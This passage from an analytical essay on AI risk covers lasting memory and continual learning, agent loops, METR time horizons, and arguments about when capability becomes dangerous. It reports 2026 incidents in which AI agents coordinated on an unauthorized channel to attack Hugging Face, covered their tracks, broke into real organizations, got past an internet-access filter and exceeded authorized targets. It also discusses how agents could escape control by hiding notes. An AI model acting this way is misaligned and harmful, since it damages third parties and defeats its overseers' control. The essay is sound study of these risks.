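A language model with frozen weights and no saved notes retains less from practice than Molaison did. It has vast knowledge and many skills from training, but practicing a task one day does not improve its performance the next.

The memory test on which GPT-5 scored zero covers three kinds of memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give four points for linking new things together, such as formatting a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. They give three points for remembering the gist of a story or event, and three for exact recall of things like a grocery list. A short written note would be enough to answer most of these questions, but it wouldn't have helped Molaison much in learning to trace the star.

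### Four substitutes for lasting memory

The simplest substitute is to keep the session going. The software leaves the whole transcript in the context window, so the model has every fact and event word for word and can also pick up patterns from earlier examples. But the transcript keeps growing, and Hendrycks and colleagues object that long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated material.

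An agent can instead write notes, which the software puts into the context window at the start of the next session. One page may replace a day's transcript. But notes restore only what the agent chose to write down, and a wrong note can mislead it until someone corrects the note. For some skills, notes work better for an AI agent than for a person. Someone who writes down how to ride a bicycle still has to practise, but an agent can save a working program and run it a month later with no loss of skill.

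With retrieval, the software keeps a database of old text, which can be far larger than the window. It turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with a new question, and pastes the passages with the closest numbers into the window. This restores facts and events when the question resembles them, but it can fail when the link is less direct. If a user asks for a birthday cake recipe, the search may not find a message from March that mentions her son's nut allergy.

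Finally, a developer can train the weights further on records of the system's use. In principle this could restore all three kinds of memory, including skills too subtle to write down, without taking up any of the window. But those weights also store what the model learned earlier, so new training can overwrite it. Researchers described this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. Transformer contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus quickly stores new memories in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex, the outer layer, changes slowly.

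Transformer calls catastrophic forgetting as inevitable in modern models as it was in the tiny ones of 35 years ago. That seems too strong, because developers routinely adjust a model's weights after its initial training without wiping out what it knows. They can mix old examples in with the new ones, protect the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or freeze the model and train a small add-on. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be such an add-on, one that keeps adjusting as the system gains experience.

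### Contortions and notebooks

Hendrycks and colleagues describe long contexts and retrieval as "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover up a weakness. In their view, a huge context window covers up the lack of long-term storage. Retrieval covers up two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall facts stored in its weights, and it has no updatable memory of its experiences. They warn that anyone who mistakes these workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

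Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, agrees that some supports only inflate a score (he calls these contortions), but argues that others extend an ability the system already has. Notebooks and calculators make people more capable, not "fake smart". To tell the two apart, he proposes testing a system with its supports intact, then damaged (say, with 30% of a database's entries corrupted), and then removed. In his invented example, one system's score falls from 80% to 45% to 20%, which indicates a contortion. Another's falls from 80% to 70% to 65%, which indicates a real extension.

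Reynolds also proposes a measure of lasting learning. A tester teaches the system something, checks that the system has learned it, and tests it again after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions without tools. The measure is the average ratio of the later scores to the first score, with each ratio capped at 1. If a system scores 0.9 at first and then 0.72, 0.45 and 0.18, the ratios are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the average is 0.5. A model with frozen weights would score about zero on anything new to it.

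This is a strict standard. Many people who once knew their friends' phone numbers by heart now rely on their phones. Without the phone, their score would drop from 100% to almost nothing, so the phone is a contortion by Reynolds's test, even though in practice they can still call their friends.

The test makes sense for deciding whether a model is intelligent in the way a person is. But danger depends on what the whole system can do, including its notes, as in the *Nature* dispute. The software that runs a model can make a large difference. *Continual Learning Exam* ran the same six models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. With feedback and a second try, the models completed an average of 28% of the work in Hermes-Agent and 17% in OpenClaw. The programs differ in more than memory, so memory may explain only part of the gap.

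Taking away a system's supports helps an operator judge how dangerous it is, because it shows whether deleting the system's notes would disable it. If it would, the operator has a way to stop the system, as long as the system can't save its notes somewhere else. A system might be able to do that, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face set up their own communication channel.

### The amnesiac with a notebook

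A man with Molaison's amnesia who wanted to rob a bank could hit a guard, but he couldn't plan the robbery over several weeks without help. With a notebook, he could read every morning what he is trying to do, what he has done so far and what comes next. He would be slow, he would miss whatever he forgot to write down, and an enemy could ruin the plan by adding a false page. But he would clearly be more dangerous than he was without the notebook, and the bank's manager would be wrong to ignore him because he has no "real" memory.

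An AI agent has several advantages over this man. It can process a hundred pages of notes in seconds. Its software can open the notes automatically, whereas he has to rediscover his notebook every morning. Many copies of the agent can share one set of notes. An agent may also do far more in one session than he could in one sitting, so it needs its notes less often.

Lasting goals don't require lasting memory either. Molaison kept the personality he had before his operation. By all accounts he was gentle, which was a big part of the reason he was harmless. A model's tendencies are in its weights, so they are present from the start of every session. If training has left a model with a tendency to cheat on tests, it can cheat in one session without any record of having cheated in an earlier one.

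How much memory a harm requires varies a great deal. These are rough judgements:

| Harm | Does it fit in one session? | Where the memory can be |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot explains to a criminal how to carry out an attack | Yes | In the criminal's head |
| An agent deletes a company's records by mistake | Yes | Nowhere, since it needs none |
| An agent breaks into a poorly protected computer | Often | In the context window |
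| An agent wins a lonely person's trust and then their savings | Rarely, since trust takes weeks | In notes on each victim |
| An agent spies inside a company's network for months | No | In notes or a database |
| An agent escapes human control and stays free | No | In notes, with its goals in the weights |

Misuse depends least on the system's memory, because the person can do the remembering. Someone can get malicious code in one chat and then, in another, ask how to hide it, and only that person needs to know the whole plan. Accidents may not need long-term memory either, because they can happen within minutes. Lasting loss of control depends on memory the most, since an agent that hides a project from its overseers has to keep what it tells them consistent from day to day.

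An AI system without lasting memory can still be dangerous through many kinds of misuse and accident. For loss of control, it is much closer to true that such a system poses no danger, but only if it can't store anything outside itself. Hendrycks and colleagues call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck on the way to AGI, but they also list several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI. These include one that can run complex cyber campaigns against power grids and one that can keep itself going indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.

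### Continual learning in late 2026

To find out whether an AI agent learns from experience, researchers can compare an agent that keeps its history with an identical one that starts afresh on every problem. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, express the difference as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

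If an agent scores 0.4 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15 / 0.6, or 25%.

In one of the six tests, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews whose tables and columns have obscure names. It can make up to 15 lookups per question and scores higher when it uses fewer, so remembering what the names mean helps its score. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

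The largest gain across the six tests was 25.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. The most expensive system, which used GPT-5.4 and maintained a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6%. Agents often kept wrong beliefs they had formed early, even when feedback showed their answers were wrong.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. Their results are a little less clear, because GPT-5.4 gained 20.2% with a retrieval system called Mem0 and 20.1% with its full history. Each test also has only tens of problems, which favours full histories. An assistant that works for a company for a year would produce far too much text for any current context window.

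Memory may make agents faster without improving their final work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents that had kept their files and history from earlier problems led agents that started fresh by 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the average lead was only 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with memory than without it.

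Agents with a history led early partly because they submitted a valid solution sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3 and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an agent's score was zero until it submitted one. Qin and colleagues also tried giving agents only the written insights from earlier problems. Relevant insights changed how the agents started and what they tried, but didn't reliably improve their final results. Most comparisons come from a single pair of runs, so small differences between agents mean little.

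Working faster can still make a system more dangerous, even if it becomes no more skilled. An intruder who has broken into ten similar networks may be fast enough to get into the eleventh before anyone notices.

*Continual Learning Exam* is harder to interpret. It contains 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task has five levels that build on one another. In one task, a chip engineer has to review an old processor design, diagnose a bug, repair it, check the design's security and write to customers about the faults. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and it fails a level if it misses any one of about 27 requirements. The best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try.

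The researchers take these scores as a sign of how hard sustained learning is for current AI. But a system that learned nothing could get nearly the same scores. If it had a 75% chance of passing each level it reached, it would complete all five levels in 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the tasks. On average it would pass

(0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵) / 5,

or about 46%, of all the levels. Later levels have more requirements, so Claude may have needed some learning just to keep up. To find out, researchers would have to run the same system with its memory wiped before each task. The paper recommends this comparison but doesn't report one.

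All three benchmarks kept the models' weights fixed, so they provide little evidence of what further training could do. The products companies now sell learn mostly by adding to a memory store. *Continual Learning Exam* describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as following preset routines for saving memories and skills, though the agent has some choice about what to keep. It places them near the bottom of a five-step scale. An agent at the top chooses its own research problems and keeps building on its findings.

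According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The results from October and November 2026 don't look like a satisfying solution, although a laboratory could have better unreleased methods.

### What learning on the job would change

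Vladimir Nesov, who takes part in online debates about AI forecasting, argues that continual learning could make AI much more useful without making it much more likely to disempower or kill humanity. He thinks training on huge amounts of text gives a model broad but shallow intelligence. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, gives it deep and creative skill, but only at tasks that developers pick and prepare. If continual learning only adapts a model's shallow intelligence to a particular job, it could put people out of work and alarm politicians while leaving the model's deep skills as narrow as before.

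Nesov makes an important exception for an AI system that could set up its own reinforcement learning, because it could give itself deep skills that nobody had chosen. He also limits his argument to the next few years. The results from Qin and colleagues fit his view fairly well, since experience helped agents start sooner but didn't lead to consistently better solutions. However, those agents learned through notes and files, and changing the weights might have a different effect.

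His argument is weaker for harms short of catastrophe. A spy inside a company's network needs to learn where the valuable files are, who has access to them and when the security staff go home. Continual learning would supply this kind of shallow knowledge about one workplace. An agent that remembers its earlier mistakes may also be able to finish much longer tasks, including harmful ones.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a much bigger change, though not soon. Transformer reports that in June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. Patel argues that once AI can learn on the job, copies of one model could work in thousands of different jobs at once and pool what they learn, whereas a surgeon can't hand twenty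 years of experience to a colleague. The model might then become superintelligent without any further research breakthrough.

Pooling would also fix a weakness in the trend version of the argument from skill to danger, which depends on many separate skills ending up in one system. But if one copy changes its weights while working for a bank and another while working for a hospital, combining the changes could damage both skills, for the same reason that new learning overwrites old. The copies would also have learned secrets about customers and patients, which the developer would have to keep out of the combined model. Sharing notes is easier, since software can copy a file to every agent in seconds, but each agent then has to find the right note among millions.

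Another worry is that a system that changes in use is no longer the one the developer tested. In the formula's terms, the developer tests θ and s as they are at release. A year later, a thousand companies could have a thousand different versions, and some might have picked up bad habits or false information that somebody planted. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, agents held on to early mistakes, which suggests that such errors could be hard to remove.

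This problem already exists on a small scale, because notes can change what an agent does even when its weights stay the same. Notes are easier to deal with because people can read them, delete a bad one, or wipe them all and return to the system they tested. If the learning is in the weights, nobody can simply read what has changed. The developer can go back to an earlier copy, but that also removes everything useful the system has learned since. A cautious developer could collect the changes and test the new version before releasing it, as software companies do with updates. This would keep the tests meaningful, but the system would learn more slowly.

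Much of the dispute between Nesov and Patel depends on how far learning in one job helps with others. Asawa et al. and Qin et al. chose series of problems with something in common, so that experience could be useful. Their results don't show whether an agent that learns accountancy on the job also gets better at breaking into computers.

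## Planning and agency

A system with an excellent memory changes nothing if it only waits for questions. It also has to act, and people often confuse three terms for this: planning, agency and autonomy. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions for its predicted later effects. Agency means acting on the world towards a goal over many steps. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without people's approval or supervision.

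A route-finding app plans the route, but the driver steers the car. A cheap robot vacuum cleaner can act for hours in an empty house with hardly any planning, since it simply turns when it bumps into a wall. A coding assistant has less autonomy when it stops for permission before every command than when it runs unattended overnight, even if its skills and plans are the same.

### From predicting text to acting

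A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer puts it inside software that runs a loop:

1. The software gives the model a goal, a list of tools (such as a web browser, a file editor or a program that runs code) and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes its next step, for example a request to open a file.
3. The software recognizes the request and carries it out.
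4. The software adds the result to the record, and the model writes another step.

The loop ends when the model writes that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on time or text. The model's weights have not changed, and it is still only continuing a text, but some of what it writes now has effects.

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong sales tax. In a chat, the owner describes the problem, and the model suggests a correction without seeing most of the shop's code. If the correction fails, the owner has to report the error. Running in a loop, the same model can open the relevant files, change a line, run a test order, read the error and try again. If each attempt has a 40% chance of working, the single chat answer works 40% of the time. At least one of five independent attempts would work 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, of the time, provided the model can tell when it has succeeded. Real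 attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the tax rules on one attempt will probably misunderstand them on the others.

Long tasks also require high reliability at each step. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre points out that if all 20 steps of a task have to go right, an agent needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed even half the time. If the agent noticed and repaired two-thirds of its mistakes, its reliability at each step would rise from 97% to 99%, and its chance of finishing the task from 54% to 82%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributed the growing length of the tasks AI could finish mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

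An agent normally gets its goal from the user's instruction. Aguirre says an AI system can also develop goals that nobody gave it, and he calls the claim that AI can't have its own goals nonsense. Such goals matter more when the system runs in a loop as an agent, because it can act on them many times before anyone reads the record. In a chat, they produce a strange answer that a person can ignore.

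### Danger as a combination of properties

The best-known account of which agents to worry about comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). His subject is loss of control, and the systems that concern him have three properties at once. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarizes them:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering and persuasion.
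- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

Carlsmith illustrates strategic awareness with questions that a strategically aware system could answer about as well as a person, such as what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. A chatbot can already answer both sensibly, but Carlsmith also requires the system to use this knowledge in making plans, and a chatbot that only answers questions may not make any. The same model, run in a loop with a goal, can use the knowledge to plan.

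Carlsmith's list fixes part of the argument that superhuman skill makes an AI system dangerous. It requires superiority only at tasks that bring power, which excludes an image generator, however good its pictures, but includes a system that is brilliant at engineering and persuasion and can't draw. The requirement of strategic awareness also rules out narrow systems like Deep Blue, which plans only chess moves.

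A system with all three properties would lead to catastrophe only if it also had goals that conflict with what people want, it sought power to achieve them, and such power-seeking grew until humanity permanently lost control.

Aguirre describes a different combination: autonomy, generality (a broad scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He takes AGI to stand for "autonomous general intelligence" and wrote in 2025 that only humans had all three properties at a high level. AlphaGo was highly capable but narrow and easy to control. A bidding program at an auction is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. He considers systems like these, with only one of the properties, the least problematic. Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and he would forbid full AGI, which has all three,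 at least until developers can show that it is controllable. He doesn't claim that other systems are harmless. He compares AGI to a pet tiger and a tool to a chainsaw, which can also hurt people.

The two accounts differ on some possible systems. A capable, general and autonomous system that didn't know people could switch it off would meet Aguirre's conditions but not Carlsmith's. It might cause terrible accidents, but it wouldn't take precautions against being stopped.

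Aguirre wants the law to hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems with all three properties and to treat passive, weak or narrow ones more leniently. The agent loop makes such a rule hard to apply. A chatbot that is already general and capable becomes much more autonomous once a customer adds fairly simple software, so a regulator who classified the model as passive would be leaving out the added software. Aguirre concedes that the properties are hard to separate, and that pushing one very far tends to increase the others.

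### Intelligence without agency

If danger comes from a combination of properties, removing one should remove much of the danger, and agency looks like the easiest to give up. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of this proposal, in which he distinguished AI tools from AI agents. He described both as calculating which action would do best by some standard, but a tool then displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps has no reason to trick a driver into taking a particular route.

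*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a much more ambitious tool called Scientist AI, which would be designed to explain the world rather than act in it or please people. A world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and an inference system would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty. If asked whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, Scientist AI would weigh the competing theories and give a probability, rather than whatever answer people were likely to approve of.

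Researchers could use such a system to speed up science. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate was above a threshold.

Setting the threshold is difficult. Suppose it is a one in 10,000 chance of harm, and an agent takes 10,000 actions that each fall just below it. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The guardrail would have to use a far stricter threshold or judge whole plans as well as single actions. It would also have to predict harm well in situations that neither people nor machines have encountered before.

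The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't settle for AI tools that only give advice. His economic argument is that users want results more than advice, just as a driver wants to reach the destination more than to have directions. Human approval also limits how fast a system can work. If a person's checks take up half the time for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. A competitor who removes the person can go much faster, and the advantage grows as the AI improves.

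Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. A program that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem will learn more from the same resources than one that is simply given data. He offers a short proof that agents never perform worse than tools. An agent can decline to act, which makes it a tool, so it should do at least as well as a tool when actions are useless and better when they help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. It also covers only performance, and a system that performs better can be more dangerous.

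The economic argument has held up very well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update on how its own staff use AI, reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. People who value agents this highly won't go back to copying code out of a chat window on the grounds that it would be safer.

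The evidence for the argument about intelligence is more mixed. Language models got most of their breadth from predicting a fixed collection of text, without taking any actions, and agency came later. Reinforcement learning then made them considerably better at mathematics and programming.

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Gwern and argue that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because training a system to be more effective also makes it more driven. Their examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. This shows initiative, but in carrying out a task that people had set.

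Gwern's objection is strongest against a plan for everyone to use tools instead of agents. It is weaker against the guardrail, because the guardrail doesn't have to compete with agents for customers. The guardrail is also software, so it could check an action much faster than a person could, with less delay. Companies would still have to pay for it and accept that it sometimes blocks harmless actions, and a company in a hurry might turn it off.

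### How long a task agents can finish

METR has the most widely used measure of what agents can do. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then puts an AI model in an agent loop, runs it six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

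p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human testers, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. The testers are also new to each task, so their times are closer to a freelancer's than to those of an employee who knows the project.

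The figures for well-known models, mostly as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives them, show how fast the horizon has grown:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
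| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to METR's chart) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information on METR's November update. Faisal also gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months, while METR's original paper found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. The table leaves out the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

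The horizon depends on the choice of 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original estimate for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. (The three hours in the table comes from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks.) The two original estimates give a b of about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. At 99% success, the curve gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

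If GPT-5 failed only because each extra minute of a task brought the same risk of a fatal mistake, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes, or 32% of its 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizon is much shorter, which suggests that the kind of task matters as well as the length. METR's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours fit this explanation. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

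The gap between 50% and 80% is reassuring about some uses of AI but not others. A company can't hand its payroll to an agent that gets it right half the time, but an intruder who can try many targets needs only one success. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of at least one success, although the failures might alert the defenders.

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used in May. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, researchers need plenty of tasks that the agent fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so its estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. A more capable model leaves even fewer failures to fit the curve to. The 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,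 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used harder tasks, but the rest of its title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". These tasks take people weeks, so METR has to estimate some of the times instead of recording them.

A more basic criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin emphasizes limitations that METR itself had listed: software scores every task automatically, the agent never has to deal with other agents, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers or threaten humanity. METR agrees that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and reports similar exponential trends but very different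 time horizons.

OpenAI's records show that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on this work would therefore be a few hours at most, less than a tenth of the horizon on METR's tasks, which is a working week. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is growing.

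Naam is right about the level, but the same records show that the agents improved quickly. In March they completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. By October they did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

Unlike running a research group, breaking into a computer often resembles METR's tidy tasks, because the intruder can tell at once whether an attempt worked, can usually try again and doesn't need anyone's good opinion. So Witkin's criticism is a good reason to doubt that agents can manage a company, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they can attack one.

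### Does the advantage end at long-term strategy?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that AI's advantage over people lies in short-term work. Whether they count work as short-term depends on how soon others can judge the result, not only on how many hours it takes. Designing a bridge or writing a program qualifies because the product can be judged as soon as it is finished, whereas running a country or a company is long-term because nobody can judge the strategy until it has played out. They expected AI engineers to be far more useful than AI chief executives.

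Their main reason is that complicated systems become unpredictable. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple one, but neither can predict much about the weather on a particular day next year. If the same holds for politics and business, a superhuman strategist could make useful predictions only a short way ahead. They also cite Swedish army entrance examinations, in which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average and chief executives of large companies only about 0.85.

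Barak and Edelman accept that somebody may build an AI with long-term goals, but they argue that it would have to defeat people who have powerful AI with short-term goals. For AI to take control, systems with long-term goals would have to be much more powerful than all others in several key fields, and Barak and Edelman saw little evidence that they would be.

METR's series doesn't refute Barak and Edelman, because a week of programming is still short-term in their sense if software can score the result at the end. They did underestimate reinforcement learning, which they thought would struggle with long sequences of actions. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a sequence of 1,000 actions reaches the reward only about once in 23,000 tries, so the system gets almost nothing to learn from. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train agents that take many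 steps. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, says that this training has worked best in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Barak and Edelman had predicted that pattern.

The November update also tested judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Barak and Edelman a little, but designing a test doesn't require long-term strategy either. A proper trial of long-term strategy would take years, and the models in it would be obsolete by the end.

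The Swedish scores are weak evidence. People may become chief executives because of ambition, family or luck, and doctors because medical schools select for high marks, so the comparison doesn't show how much better companies would do under more intelligent leaders. The scores also cover only the range of human ability. And AI doesn't need better foresight than people to have an advantage over them, because thousands of copies working day and night could carry out an ordinary plan faster than any human organization could respond.

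Barak and Edelman say that short-term AI can be risky too. Their argument is about AI taking over the world, and a system can escape its operators' control for a weekend without trying to take over the world.

### The incidents of 2026

That happened in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, about a week after the attack.

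METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked rather than to steal the answers.

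This motive is close to what Barak and Edelman's account would predict. The agents' goal was a good result on a test, which is a very short-term goal. They still did harm, because their way of pursuing it involved somebody else's computers.

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three real organizations during tests dating back to April, which Anthropic had set up incorrectly. Mythos 5 had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped the September training run and paused other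 work with its most capable models.

These attacks required more than one narrow skill, but the agents didn't need to match people's general intelligence. The agents at Hugging Face had to divide up work, read one another's messages and adapt to what they found, which no chess engine could do. But in the same year, OpenAI's agents failed most half-day research tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Yet *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of Sol's successor, reports that Sol, running without the usual safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time in a test of how models respond to difficult or impossible tasks, which OpenAI designed with the Hugging Face incident in mind.

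Numbers also made up for a lack of reliability. Since the 700 agents shared what they learned, one success could help all the others.

The agents had Carlsmith's three properties to different degrees. They were skilled at a task that brings power, and they planned. They also showed a limited form of strategic awareness, because they tried to cover their tracks and so took some account of what people would do if they noticed. They showed no sign of planning to gain or keep power over people.

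The faulty tests explain much of the agents' behavior. An agent told to break into a practice computer needs to know which computers are part of the exercise. If its developer has mistakenly connected the exercise to the internet, the agent may treat a real company as another target. A test with no honest solution increases this risk, because a persistent agent will keep looking for any way to score. With correct settings, the agents in Anthropic's tests could not have reached any real organizations.

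But a bad setup only gives a system the opportunity to attack. Deep Blue could have run in the same faulty test for a year without attacking anyone. Companies also often make configuration mistakes, and they will deliberately give agents internet access because much useful work requires it. Those agents need to be safe even when their operators make mistakes.

It is unclear whether newer models overreach less. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases on the test where Sol did so in 48%. The UK government's AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking in a different test. According to TNW, an early version of Astra with its security filters switched off completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The institute counted only completed attacks, so failed attempts did not add to either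 rate. Astra's higher rate may mean that it was more inclined to attack, or only that it was better at completing attacks.

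## Whether a smarter system is a more dangerous one

If the early version of Astra completed more attacks only because it was better at them, its extra ability made it more dangerous without any change in what it was inclined to do. Premise 3 is a more general claim, that anything smarter than people is unusually dangerous. But ability determines only what a system could do, and how much harm it does also depends on its goals and on what people let it control.

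### Two senses of "intelligence"

Philosophers usually discuss a more careful argument than the plain one:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Bostrom named the second premise the orthogonality thesis, after the two axes of a graph, where you can't tell a point's position on one axis from its position on the other. The standard example is a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips.

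Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both premises but argue that they are true only in different senses of "intelligence". The first premise is about general intelligence, like a human's but greater. The second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If they are right, the argument has the same fault as the plain version, in which "smart" changes meaning partway through.

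They argue that using one sense of "intelligence" in both premises doesn't help. If both are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful, because people can think about their goals and sometimes change them. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether this was a good way to spend a life.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaGo was superhuman at finding ways to win at Go, and it threatened nobody because it evaluated only positions on the board. To become a threat, it would have to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think of all this couldn't also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go.

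They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who follows orders, and a general, who keeps working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general is still pursuing a goal she had from the start. Their adult who lets a child win at chess presumably also had a goal from the start, which was for the child to enjoy the game. Both examples show people taking a wider view to serve goals they already have, which a purely instrumental intelligence could also do.

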